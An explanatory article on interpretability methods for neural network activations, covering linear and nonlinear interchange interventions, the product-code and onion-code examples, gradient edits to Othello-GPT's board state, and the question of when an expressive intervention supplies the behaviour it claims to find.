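# Nonlinear and manifold-aware interventions on neural network activations

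## Linear interventions and why some codes escape them

A neural network turns its input into an output by computing a long list of numbers, called an activation vector, at each layer. Researchers can record these vectors and look for patterns, but to show that the network uses a pattern, they have to change the numbers during a run and see what happens to the output. Most methods for doing this assume that a network stores each piece of information along a straight direction, or in a flat subspace spanned by several directions. Some information is stored in other ways, such as on a curve, in the product of two numbers, or in the length of the vector, and a change along a straight direction can miss it. Researchers have therefore built more flexible interventions, but a flexible enough intervention can produce the expected output even if the network never stored the information being tested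 for.

### Activations, probes and steering

An *activation* is the vector of numbers that a network computes at one layer while processing an input. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, the input is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer has one activation per token position. At each position, every layer adds its output to a running vector called the *residual stream*. If x enters a layer that computes f(x), then x + f(x) enters the next layer. An edit to the residual stream at one layer therefore carries forward to all later layers, unless one of them cancels it.

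A *probe* is a small model, usually a linear classifier, that researchers train to read a variable from activations, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that later layers use it. *Steering* changes activations during a run to move the output toward a chosen value or style. The simplest form replaces an activation h with h + αv, where v is a fixed vector and α is an adjustable strength. A common choice for v is the difference between the mean activations of two classes of input. *Erasure* changes activations so that probes of a given kind can no longer predict a chosen concept from them. *ReFT* (2024), a paper on adapting language models by editing their activations, takes the success of such methods as evidence that activations carry rich semantic structure.

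The usual justification for these tools is the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 447 new papers that used the term in 2025, against 11 in 2023. They distinguish a strong version, in which all features that networks use are directions, from a weak version, in which some are. The weak version has a good deal of support, including evidence of linear codes for the sentiment of film reviews and the latitude and longitude of places. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) collects general reasons to expect linear codes. Networks consist largely of affine transformations (multiplication by a matrix plus a constant), which can act on directions with little distortion. Layer normalization,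 which rescales activations, may also favor information that survives rescaling.

The strong version is almost certainly false for transformer language models, according to the same work. Lee and colleagues list as counterexamples recurrent networks that store token positions in concentric layers, and language models that place the days of the week on a circle or numbers on a spiral. A *nonlinear code* stores a variable so that no fixed direction or linear subspace isolates it. Whether an example counts can depend on the intervention. The circle of weekdays lies in a plane, so copying the activations in that whole plane from one run to another should transfer the day, but moving in a straight line from Monday to Thursday passes through points off the circle.

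### Swapping part of an activation

In an *interchange intervention*, also known as activation patching, the network runs on one input, the base, while part of its activation takes the value it has on another input, the source. The new value thus comes from the network itself. The crudest version copies the whole activation, but that transfers everything about the source at once and cannot show which part carries which variable. To isolate a variable one copies only a subspace. Let h be the base's activation, a vector of d numbers, and h′ the source's. Let R be a matrix with k rows, each a direction of length one and all at right angles to each other. The linear swap, in the form that *ReFT* gives it, is then

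h ← h + Rᵀ(Rh′ − Rh)

Here Rh and Rh′ are the coordinates of the two activations along the k directions. Rᵀ turns their difference into a vector of d numbers, and adding this vector to the base makes it match the source along those directions. The component of the base orthogonal to the k directions does not change.

The formula does not say which directions to choose. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, proposed to learn them, and called the method *distributed alignment search* (DAS). They start from a hypothesized algorithm, a short program with named intermediate variables that solves the same task as the network. Since they wrote the program, they can work out what it would output on the base input if one of its variables took the value it has on the source input. This counterfactual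 output serves as the training label c. DAS adjusts R by gradient descent until the swap makes the network produce c, and leaves the network's own weights frozen. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, write the training loss over N pairs of inputs as

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log p(cᵢ | xᵢ, ĥᵢ)

where xᵢ is the base input, ĥᵢ the activation after the swap, and p the probability that the network then assigns to the label. One can also picture DAS as a rotation of the whole activation, after which the method swaps the first k coordinates and rotates back. In practice only the k directions matter, and *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, learns just those to save computation. The score is the *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives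 the output that the hypothesized algorithm predicts.

Often, an intervention on individual neurons fails only because the activations need to be rotated first. Geiger and colleagues describe a tiny network for logical AND whose hidden layer rotates its two inputs by 20 degrees. Take (false, true) as the base and (true, true) as the source. Giving the first variable its source value should change the output to true. Copying the first neuron from the source doesn't do this, because each neuron mixes both inputs. The intervention works if we rotate the activations back by 20 degrees, swap in the source's first coordinate, and then undo that rotation. Geiger and colleagues also trained a network to judge whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, meaning both are equal or both are unequal. DAS found the two equality relations in this network with an IIA of 100 percent, while the best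 search over groups of neurons reached 60 percent.

### A variable stored in a product

No rotation is enough when an activation has two coordinates, h₁ and h₂, and encodes a true/false variable as the sign of their product. The states (1, 1) and (−1, −1) mean true, while (1, −1) and (−1, 1) mean false. Suppose the four states occur equally often and later layers use this sign to produce the answer.

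Linear tools fail here even before any swap. The two true states have mean (0, 0), as do the two false states, so the difference-of-means steering vector is zero. A linear probe also fails. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on concept erasure, proves that when all classes have the same mean activation, no linear predictor can achieve a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. The theorem covers every convex loss, including the cross-entropy used to train most classifiers. (A straight line can still put three of the four states on the correct side, but this does not bring the expected loss below that of the best constant.) By the standard of linear erasure, the variable is already gone, so the erasure procedure in *LEACE* would leave these activations unchanged, even though the network's answer depends on the variable.

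Copying only h₁ from the source turns the base (h₁, h₂) into (h′₁, h₂). The product becomes h′₁h₂, but the source's product is h′₁h′₂, so the sign is right only when base and source agree in h₂. If the base is (1, 1), the source (−1, 1) correctly changes true to false. The source (1, −1) is also false, but copying its h₁ leaves the base unchanged, so the result is still true. Over all sixteen pairs of base and source, the IIA is 50 percent.

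The direction (1, 1) fails in a different way. With R = (1, 1)/√2, the base (1, 1) has coordinate √2 along this direction and the source (1, −1) has coordinate 0, so the swap moves the base to (0, 0), where the product is zero and means neither true nor false. Every pair with different truth values fails like this, landing either at (0, 0) or at a point such as (2, 0), with one coordinate equal to zero. The swap succeeds only when the base and source already have the same truth value, which is again 50 percent of pairs.

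Some directions in between do better, but none is right for every pair. Let R point at an angle θ to the h₁ axis and keep (1, 1) as the base. The source (1, −1) then sends the base to (1 − sin 2θ, cos 2θ), and the source (−1, 1) sends it to (−cos 2θ, 1 − sin 2θ). The products of the coordinates in these two results are equal in size and opposite in sign. Both products should be negative because both sources are false, but at most one can be. The same problem occurs with each of the other three bases, so at least four of the sixteen pairs fail and the IIA cannot exceed 75 percent. An angle of 30 degrees achieves this maximum. The only other linear swap copies both coordinates, which replaces the whole activation and so does not isolate any part of it.

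### Swapping through an invertible map

What the example needs is a change of coordinates that is not a rotation. An *alignment map* φ is an invertible function from activations to new coordinates, some of which are supposed to hold the chosen variable. The general interchange intervention applies φ to both activations, swaps the chosen coordinates and maps the result back:

h ← φ⁻¹((I − D)φ(h) + Dφ(h′))

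D is a diagonal matrix with ones for the coordinates to swap and zeros for the rest, and I is the identity matrix. If φ is a rotation, this reduces to the linear swap. Geiger and colleagues already noted that their method would stay well defined for nonlinear maps that are invertible and differentiable, though it would be harder to implement efficiently. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023), a general theory of when an algorithm counts as a faithful simplification of a network, defines the intervention for any bijective (one-to-one and onto) translation of the variables.

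For the product code, a suitable map is φ(h) = (h₁h₂, h₂), with inverse φ⁻¹(z₁, z₂) = (z₁/z₂, z₂). In the new coordinates, the base (1, 1) stays (1, 1) and the source (1, −1) becomes (−1, −1). Swapping in the source's first coordinate gives (−1, 1), which φ⁻¹ maps to the activation (−1, 1). This encodes false, the source's value. For any base with h₂ ≠ 0, the swap produces (h′₁h′₂/h₂, h₂), whose product is h′₁h′₂, the same as the source's. At h₂ = 0, φ is not invertible because it sends every point (h₁, 0) to (0, 0). The table compares the three swaps for the base (1, 1).

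| Source | Correct value | Swap h₁ | Swap the direction (1, 1) | Swap h₁h₂ through φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | true | (1, 1), true | (1, 1), true | (1, 1), true |
| (−1, −1) | true | (−1, 1), false | (−1, −1), true | (1, 1), true |
| (1, −1) | false | (1, 1), true | (0, 0), neither | (−1, 1), false |
| (−1, 1) | false | (−1, 1), false | (0, 0), neither | (−1, 1), false |

### Too weak and too strong

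*Expressivity* is the range of functions an intervention method can fit. In the example, a method that allows only rotations and one swapped coordinate is not expressive enough to reach an IIA above 75 percent, so a researcher using it might well wrongly conclude that the network computes the variable only roughly or not at all.

Too much expressivity leads to the opposite error, *supplying the behavior*, in which a trained intervention computes or triggers the target output itself instead of showing how the network normally produces it. This can happen in the example if the activation has a third coordinate h₃ that holds the truth value, 1 for true and −1 for false, and later layers use only h₃, so that h₁ and h₂ have no effect on the output. With the map φ(h) = (h₁h₂, h₂, h₁h₂h₃), the third new coordinate is always 1 on natural activations. After the first coordinate is swapped, φ⁻¹ sets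 h₃ to the third coordinate divided by the first, 1/(h′₁h′₂), which is the source's truth value. The IIA is 100 percent even though the network does not use the product, because the map has tied h₁h₂, which only distinguishes inputs, to h₃, which drives the output. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove under fairly weak assumptions that if φ is unrestricted, some map will match any network to any algorithm.

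Linear interventions can also mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes a swap along a single direction that mixes two parts of the activation. One part varies with the input but has no effect on the output, while the other could affect the output but is normally dormant. Swapping along this direction lets variation in the first part activate the second. Geiger and colleagues had looked for a similar problem by running DAS on untrained networks that performed at chance. IIA did not rise in small networks, but it did once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) reports that intervening on a learned subspace often shifts the output more than copying the whole activation does, by a median factor of two to three on the CausalGym benchmark. Tanyel and Ayvaz trace most of this excess to training losses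 that keep rewarding a larger effect.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that involves both errors. The language model Llama 3.1 8B solves two-digit additions with over 99 percent accuracy, and a natural hypothesis is that it computes a carry variable, which is true when the ones digits add up to more than 9. Rotations fail to find one. This might mean that the code is too complicated for a rotation, or that the model adds in some other way. The researchers then used a slightly more flexible map, a rotation followed by an invertible linear map on only two coordinates, and the swaps changed the tens digit much as the hypothesis predicts. But the new map had combined two directions, one that separates inputs with a carry from inputs without one, and another that moves the answer up or down by ten. Removing both directions lowered accuracy on addition only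 from 99.1 to 98.8 percent. The rotation's failure may therefore have been the more accurate result. Whether the model has a carry variable remains open, and both high and low IIA scores need to be checked with further tests.

### Activations that the network never produces

Natural activations lie approximately in a curved region, the *activation manifold*, which has much lower dimension than the full activation space. An activation unlike any that the network produces on ordinary inputs is *off-manifold*. In the product example the natural states are the four corners of a square, so (0, 0) and (2, 0) are off-manifold. The nonlinear swap can also produce off-manifold activations if h₂ varies a little. For example, a base with h₂ = 0.1 and a source with product 1 yield the activation (10, 0.1). Later layers were not trained on such points, so they may not respond sensibly to them. Grant and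 colleagues show that swaps can easily produce off-manifold activations. If the natural activations fill a disk of radius r, then combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), at a distance of r√2 from the center. They prove that every shape other than a box with sides parallel to the axes has this problem. They also measured departures from the manifold in language models for difference-of-means edits, DAS, and other methods.

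Some departures from natural activations do no harm, because later layers ignore them. Others activate parts of the network that natural inputs leave inactive. Grant and colleagues built a toy circuit in which adding the difference of class means seems to work as intended, turning class B into class A. But for one of the two class B inputs, the change works only through a hidden unit that no natural input of either class activates. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a related problem with steering along a straight line, which tends to push a model's predictions away from the intended distribution, while steering along the manifold keeps them closer to it. An intervention can also fail when it stays among natural activations. Swapping h₁ in the product example always produces one of the four natural states, but half the time that state has the wrong truth value.

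Methods that go beyond the linear swap differ in where they add flexibility. Gradient search assumes no particular shape for the code and adjusts an activation step by step until a nonlinear probe classifies it as desired. Scaling changes a vector's length, for codes that store information in magnitude. Kernel methods implicitly map activations into a larger space, whose coordinates can include products such as h₁h₂, and apply a linear method there. Invertible neural networks learn φ itself. A hypernetwork, a network that generates the settings of another procedure, can choose where and what to swap for each input. For variables such as weekdays or ages, researchers fit a curve through the activations and steer along it, or learn a measure of distance under which the shortest path follows the manifold. Generative models learn what natural activations look like and move an edited activation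 back toward them.

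## Othello-GPT: editing a board state by gradient descent through a probe

The best-known use of gradient search is on Othello-GPT, a small transformer that predicts moves in the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained this network and looked for the board state in its activations. Linear probes did poorly, but probes with a hidden layer recovered the board almost perfectly. The researchers then used the gradients of these nonlinear probes to edit the board state encoded in the activations, and the network's predicted moves changed to fit the new board. A year later, other researchers showed that linear probes also work if they predict a slightly different variable.

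### The network and its probes

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, which starts with four discs in the center. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the same color, and the trapped discs then change color. A disc's color therefore depends on who placed it and on later moves.

Othello-GPT has eight layers and a residual stream of 512 numbers at each position. It takes a list of moves, each naming one of the 60 playable squares, and outputs a probability for every possible next move. Li and colleagues never gave it the rules or the board. They trained the main version on 20 million games of random legal moves. On new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93.29 percent for an untrained network. Memorization can't explain this, because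 a model trained without any games that open with C5, one of the four possible first moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02 percent on unseen games.

For each of the 64 squares, Li and colleagues trained a probe to predict whether the square is black, white or empty. Their linear probe computes p = softmax(Wh), where h is the activation at the latest move, W is a learned matrix with one row per state, and softmax turns the three scores into probabilities. The nonlinear probe adds a hidden layer:

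p = softmax(V ReLU(Uh))

U and V are learned matrices, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The linear probes had an error rate of at least 20.4 percent at every layer, not much better than their 26.7 percent on an untrained network. The two-layer probes' error rate fell to 1.7 percent after layer 7, but stayed above 25 percent on the untrained network.

The comparison with the untrained network matters because a sufficiently expressive probe could work out the board from the moves by itself. An untrained network's activations also carry some information about the moves, but the two-layer probe could not recover the board from them. (Control tasks, in which a probe must learn arbitrary labels, address the same concern.) Li and colleagues concluded that the trained network computes the board state and appears to encode it nonlinearly.

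### Changing one square

Suppose we want to change square E6 from white to black after a given sequence of moves. The edit has four steps.

1. Run the network up to a chosen layer and take the activation h at the latest move.
2. Apply the probe for E6 and compute the loss L = −log p(black), which is large when the probe assigns a low probability to black.
3. Keep the probe's weights fixed and change the activation to reduce the loss, h ← h − α ∂L/∂h, where α is the step size. Repeat this for several steps.
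4. Put the new activation back into the network, compute the next layer, and edit its output in the same way. Continue to the last layer, which produces the move prediction.

Step 3 is ordinary gradient descent, except that it adjusts the activation instead of the weights. For the two-layer probe, the chain rule gives

∂L/∂h = Uᵀ G Vᵀ (p − t)

where t is the target, with a one for black and zeros for white and empty, and G is a diagonal matrix with ones for the hidden units that are active and zeros for the others. Since different activations switch on different hidden units, the direction of the edit depends on where it starts. A linear probe has the gradient Wᵀ(p − t), which is always a combination of the same three directions.

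The product code from the previous section illustrates this flexibility. Suppose a probe gives the probability of "true" as a logistic function of h₁h₂, and we want to change the activation (1, 0.8) from true to false. The gradient is proportional to (h₂, h₁), so the first step moves against (0.8, 1) and reduces h₂ faster than h₁. With small steps, the activation follows the curve h₁² − h₂² = 0.36, crosses to the false side at (0.6, 0), and reaches (1, −0.8), which is the original activation with the sign of h₂ reversed, as we wanted. But nothing in the method stops it there, because the loss keeps falling as the activation moves further out. The activation can also get stuck if it starts at exactly (1, 1), because both coordinates then shrink at the same rate and it approaches (0, 0) without ever crossing to the false side.

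Step 4 is necessary because a later layer can undo the edit. Attention brings in information from earlier moves, whose activations still encode the old board. In one example, Li and colleagues changed the color of the disc on C4 after the fifth layer, but the probe at the next layer showed the original color again. The new color persisted after they repeated the edit at later layers.

### Natural and unreachable boards

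Changing a disc can change which moves are legal. If a row has a black disc, a white disc and an empty square, in that order, Black can play on the empty square because this traps the white disc. If the white disc is changed to black, that move becomes illegal unless it traps a disc along another line. Li and colleagues tested whether the network's predictions follow such changes in 1,000 cases where legal play could produce the edited board and 1,000 where it could not. The second set is a harder test because the network cannot have seen those boards in training.

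To score a case, they counted the N legal moves on the edited board and took the network's N most probable moves. The error is the number of illegal moves among these plus the number of legal moves missing from them. Without an edit, the average error was 2.68 on the first set and 2.59 on the second. The best edits, which started at layer 4, reduced this to 0.12 and 0.06. Every illegal move in the top N displaces a legal one, so each mistake adds two to the error, and an average of 0.12 means that at most 6 percent of cases had any mistake.

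The results depended on the layer where editing started. Editing the earliest layers, which have not yet formed a reliable board state, made the results worse. Editing only the deepest layers changed the probe's output but left too few layers for the network to adjust its moves. Editing one square might also accidentally change the other 63, which share the same activation. Li and colleagues tried adding a penalty for these changes, but surprisingly, it did not clearly help. With edits starting one layer later than the best setting, the error was 0.22 without the penalty and between 0.19 and 0.77 with it.

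They also used the edits to find which squares matter for a prediction, by changing one square at a time and recording how much the probability of the top move fell. In the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost always the ones that made the move legal. A second network, trained on championship games, also depended on many other squares, as one might expect since it predicts the moves of strong players.

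### Did the edit supply the moves?

The main reason to think the edit does not itself supply the new move predictions is that the probe was trained only on board states, never on legal moves, and the loss in each edit concerns a single square. DAS, by contrast, trains on the counterfactual outputs themselves. Finding the legal moves on the edited board requires checking the lines around each empty square. The edit does not do this, so the network's later layers must, which is good evidence that they use the board state. Li and colleagues did choose the starting layer by the number of errors in the predicted moves, but they used one setting for all cases, and one setting cannot contain the legal moves for a thousand different positions.

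An edit might also raise or lower the probability of certain moves directly, without changing any board state that the network uses. This could happen because late activations contain information about the coming move, and a probe could infer part of the board from it. If this were the main effect, editing only the deepest layers should have worked best, but it did not.

The procedure offers much less protection against unnatural activations. Gradient descent can make any change that alters the probe's output, including changes that never occur in real games. Adversarial examples for image classifiers work in the same way, since a change that a person would hardly notice can alter the predicted class. An adversarial activation might change the probe's output without affecting later layers, or it might affect them through a mechanism that is inactive in normal play. The low error counts make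 the first outcome unlikely in most of the test cases. They are weaker evidence against the second, because all the benchmark scores that Li and colleagues report measure the predicted moves, and none compares the edited activation with natural ones. For a reachable board, one could compare the edited activation with the activation from a real game that leads to that board. No real game leads to an unreachable board, so edits toward one must leave the manifold to some extent.

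Both problems also occur in practice in other game-playing networks. *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar, 2026) edited a chess transformer by adding vectors from linear probes. With vectors half as long as the normalized activation, the edits succeeded 88 percent of the time, as measured by the probability of legal moves. Much shorter vectors had little or no effect, and vectors more than about five times as long as the activation made the network output nonsense.

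*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes networks in which a board-state probe and the move predictor take the same activation as input, but the gradients of their losses are almost orthogonal. If g is the probe's gradient and m is the move predictor's, a small step −αg changes the move loss by about −α g·m, which is close to zero. Editing that activation through the probe would therefore change the probe's output but hardly affect the moves. The paper takes this as a sign that the causal link between the decoded board and the predicted move is weak. However, it compares the gradients only at the activation that feeds directly into the move predictor. In Othello-GPT, edits to the deepest layers also work poorly, even though edits that start earlier work well, so the networks in that study may still use a board state at an earlier stage.

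### "Mine" and "yours" instead of black and white

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) studied the same trained network but labeled the squares differently. A disc is "mine" if it belongs to the player who moves next and "yours" if it belongs to the opponent, so a disc that keeps its color changes label when the turn passes. With these labels, linear probes were 99.6 percent accurate at the best layer. With the labels black, white and empty, linear probes reached only 75 percent and two-layer probes reached 98.7 percent.

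The relation between the two labelings is the product code of the previous section. Let s be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is, and let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". The color of a disc is then

c = s × m

with 1 for black and −1 for white. If the network stores m along a direction, there may be no direction for c, because the same value of m means black on one turn and white on the next. A two-layer probe can still recover the color if the activation also contains information about whose turn it is. In that case the probe, and not the network, computes the product.

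Relative labels are simpler for a network that has to predict legal moves. With "mine" and "yours", the rule for a legal move is the same on every turn: there must be a line of "yours" discs with a "mine" disc at the end. With black and white, the network would need a separate rule for each player. Nanda and colleagues also found attention heads that attend only to the moves of the player about to move, or only to the opponent's moves.

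They then replaced the gradient search with ordinary steering, adding α times the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activation at every layer. They used Li and colleagues' error measure.

| Change to the board | No edit | Gradient edit | Vector edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's color | 2.723 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Editing along a fixed direction works at least as well as searching through a nonlinear probe, and is much easier to interpret. It is also less likely to produce adversarial solutions, because the direction is the same for every activation, although a large α can still push the activation off-manifold. As with the gradient method, the edit worked only when applied at enough layers. Nanda and colleagues suggest that later layers may still use information written before the edit, or may undo it.

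The result also explains why the gradient edits worked despite the less suitable labels. The player to move stays the same during a single edit, so changing a disc from black to white also switches it between "mine" and "yours". In principle, gradient descent could also have produced the target probe output by changing the information about whose turn it is. That would have left the disc's "mine" or "yours" code unchanged, and the legal moves probably would not have changed correctly. The low error counts suggest that gradient descent mostly found the direction the network uses.

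So a successful nonlinear edit can show that a network uses some information without showing that it encodes that information nonlinearly. Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions", since black and white are the obvious labels to a person watching the game. They also give the example of a network that predicts gravitational forces. If one of its neurons equals the squared distance between two objects, the network encodes distance nonlinearly, but it encodes squared distance, the quantity in Newton's law, linearly. Before adopting a more expressive probe or alignment map, a researcher should therefore check whether a simple one would work for a different variable. It will not always work, and success with new labels in one network does not mean that every apparently nonlinear code has a linear description.

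*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) re-analyzed the trained network and found the strongest evidence for an internal board with the relative labels. Garg compared his probes with a baseline that predicts the board without working out which discs have changed color. The baseline uses only who placed each disc, and when, and gets about 80 percent of squares right. His linear probe for black, white and empty reached 74 percent, so it gives no evidence that the network keeps track of the changes. His two-layer probe reached 89 percent, which is 45 percent of the way from the baseline to a perfect score. (He trained on fewer positions than Li and colleagues, so his probes are less accurate than theirs.) The linear probe for "mine", "yours" and empty reached 99 percent, or 92 percent of the way.

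### How far the finding extends

Several groups have repeated parts of the work with other networks. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of T5, LLaMA-2 and Mistral. When trained on the full synthetic dataset, the models predicted illegal moves less than 0.1 percent of the time. Linear maps closely aligned the activations of different models, which suggests that the models learn similar features of the game. This comparison is correlational, so it does not show how the models use those features.

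*MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) studies networks that learn two versions of the game at once. In one variant, trapped discs disappear instead of changing color. The probe directions for ordinary Othello and for this variant have a cosine similarity of only about 0.67, where 1 would mean identical directions. Yet adding a direction from the ordinary game's probe changed the board state in the variant almost as effectively as adding one from the variant's own probe. This causal evidence makes it less likely that the edits work through some accidental feature of the positions used to train a probe.

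They also trained a network on both ordinary Othello and a copy with shuffled move tokens. The probe directions for the two games were nearly unrelated, with a similarity of 0.03, but a rotation raised the similarity to 0.98. In 512 dimensions, a rotation can align even random directions to 0.68, so the 0.98 alone overstates the match. There is stronger evidence from the network's predictions. After a single rotation of its activations, applied at any layer but the last, the network could continue an ordinary game with nearly perfect predictions for the shuffled one.

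The directions in a linear code can also share structure. Linear probes use 192 directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three states. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, instead learned a vector r for each square and a vector f for each state. Their probe maps the activation linearly to a matrix B and scores each combination as rᵀBf. This score is linear in the activation, even though it multiplies square and state vectors together. The probe reached 99 percent accuracy with 57.5 percent as many parameters as the linear probes. Edits based on either kind of probe had close to zero errors in 1,000 test cases, even when they changed several squares at once. But the researchers tried many combinations of edit strengths for every test case, which makes low errors easier to obtain than with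 one fixed setting. They also do not claim that the network builds the board from separate square and state vectors.

Late in the game, the network may not rely only on the board state to predict legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30 it often computes the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. It may be using simpler rules when few squares are empty and most of those are legal. But vector edits still reduced the average error in late positions from 1.988 to 0.112, so the network still uses the board. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) report that the total probability of illegal moves rises as the game goes on, to 7.1 percent at move 58. This is a stricter measure than the 0.01 percent error rate of Li and colleagues, who checked only the top prediction. Linear probes can also distinguish legal from illegal moves in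 the activations, but Cao and colleagues leave testing this by editing the activations to future work.

The training data also matter. Cao and colleagues cite earlier work by Vafa and colleagues on a version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games. That network can predict a move after one sequence but reject it after another that leads to the same board. When the researchers replaced a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of the games it produced were invalid. The version trained on random games did not have these problems, and Nanda and colleagues edited that version. The results of that edit therefore do not show that a network trained on expert play relies on a board state to the same degree.

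## Recurrent networks that store sequences by magnitude

Researchers found that an apparently nonlinear code in Othello-GPT was linear under different labels. Small recurrent networks that memorize and repeat a list of tokens are a harder case. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) found that the smallest of these networks use the same directions for a token wherever it occurs in the list, and mark its position by the scale at which they store it. They call this an *onion representation* because the network reads the largest layer first, then removes it to get at the next. Adding the right vector at the right scale changes one token in the list. But the same edit also works on larger networks whose code is linear, so a successful edit doesn't by itself show which code a network uses.

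### Two tokens in the same directions

A recurrent network reads one token at a time and keeps a single activation vector, the hidden state, which it updates at every step. Csordás and colleagues used gated recurrent units (GRUs), whose update is

hₜ = (1 − zₜ) ⊙ hₜ₋₁ + zₜ ⊙ uₜ

Here uₜ is new content that depends on the current token and the previous state, ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate, and zₜ holds a gate between 0 and 1 for each coordinate, or channel. A gate of 1 overwrites its channel and a gate of 0 leaves it unchanged. If all gates are 1 for the first token and 0.1 for the second, the state is 0.9u₁ + 0.1u₂, so the second token makes up much less of it than the first.

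To simplify, suppose each token x has a vector vₓ, all of length one and at right angles to each other, and the network stores the pair (a, b) as

h = v_a + 0.1v_b

To repeat the pair, the network outputs the token whose vector is strongest in h, which is a, and then subtracts v_a. This leaves 0.1v_b, so the next output is b. (*The primacy model*, a theory of how people recall short lists, has similar steps: activation declines along the list, and recall repeatedly picks the most active item and suppresses it.)

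To change b to c, we add 0.1(v_c − v_b), which gives v_a + 0.1v_c, the state for (a, c). The scale has to be right. Adding v_c − v_b at full size would give v_a − 0.9v_b + v_c, where c is as strong as a. Adding only 0.01(v_c − v_b) would leave b stronger than c, so the output would not change.

No linear subspace belongs to the second position alone. Take (a, b) as the base and (c, d) as the source, and swap along the rows of a matrix R, as in DAS. The coordinates change by

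R(v_c − v_a) + 0.1R(v_d − v_b)

For the swap to leave the first token unchanged, the first term must be zero for every choice of a and c. The second term contains differences between the same token vectors, so it is then zero too, and the swap does nothing. Along any direction that distinguishes two tokens, their difference is ten times larger in the first position than in the second. Similarly, the number 4.7 stores a 4 and a 7 on a single line, and adding 0.2 changes the second digit to 9, but no direction on the line represents only the second digit.

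The vectors for two sequences sometimes differ only in magnitude. For example, the list (a) gives v_a and the list (a, a) gives 1.1v_a, which points in the same direction.

Longer lists need more layers, with scales 1, γ, γ² and so on. The scales after the first add up to less than γ/(1 − γ), which is less than 1 when γ is below one half, so the first token stays the strongest even if all the later tokens are the same. Csordás and colleagues built a toy model with γ = 0.4 that adds tokens at these scales and subtracts each one as it outputs it. The model learned only the token vectors and an output layer, and all five copies reached perfect accuracy.

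### Searching for subspaces first

The researchers trained GRUs with hidden states of 48 to 1,024 numbers on a million random sequences, each with one to nine tokens from a vocabulary of 30. After a start signal, the network had to repeat the sequence autoregressively, receiving each of its own outputs as the next input. The hidden state at the end of the input has to contain the whole sequence, so they intervened there.

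Their first hypothesis was that each position has its own subspace. They tested it with a version of DAS that learns a rotation and assigns each rotated coordinate to one position or to none. In each test they chose about half the positions at random, replaced the values in those positions' subspaces with values from a source sequence, and required the network to output the correct mixture of the original and source sequences. This worked well only with 512 or more channels.

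The second hypothesis was that the network stores pairs of neighboring tokens, called bigrams, a change of variable similar to using "mine" and "yours" for Othello. This would help with autoregressive input, because a network that has just output d could look for a stored pair beginning with d and output its second token. Repeated tokens would still require another mechanism. To replace one token, the researchers swapped the subspaces of both pairs that contain it. This worked for networks with 256 or more channels, about half the time with 128, and almost never with 64.

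They then found that in a network with 1,024 channels, the gates of different channels close sharply at different positions, so each channel keeps the token that arrived just before its gate closed. In a network with 64 channels, all the gates close gradually and together, so later tokens enter at smaller and smaller scales, which suggested the onion code.

### Learning the scales

To replace the token at position j, the onion intervention adds a scaled difference of two learned vectors:

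h ← h + sⱼ ⊙ (E[new] − E[old])

sⱼ = gγʲ + βj + b

E holds one vector for each of the 30 tokens. The researchers trained it from scratch and kept it separate from the GRU's own token embeddings. The scale sⱼ and the learned vectors g, γ, β and b each have one value per channel. The exponential term is the main one, and the others let the scale depart from a pure exponential. The table gives average accuracies over five runs, in percent.

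| Hidden size | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network repeats the sequence | 95 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Swap position subspaces | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| Swap bigram subspaces | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Onion intervention | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

At size 64, the onion intervention reaches 87 percent and the bigram intervention 1 percent. This comparison is fairer than the one with position subspaces, because both methods change a single token at a time, while the position test changes about half of them. With γ and β fixed at 1, the onion intervention's accuracy falls to 21 percent. The scale is then a constant plus j, so it changes by the same amount at every step and in every channel. Much of the intervention's accuracy therefore depends on the learned scales. The full intervention still falls ten points short of the network's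 own accuracy, so the formula only approximates the code.

### The role of autoregressive input

An onion code is useful only if the decoder removes each layer after reading it. In these networks, the GRU receives the token it has just output as feedback, which determines the vector it subtracts. To test whether this step is necessary, Csordás and colleagues trained several probes to recover the whole sequence from the final state of the 64-channel networks. A linear probe was 1 percent accurate and a multilayer probe 4 percent. A new GRU decoder reached 98 percent with feedback but 25 percent without it.

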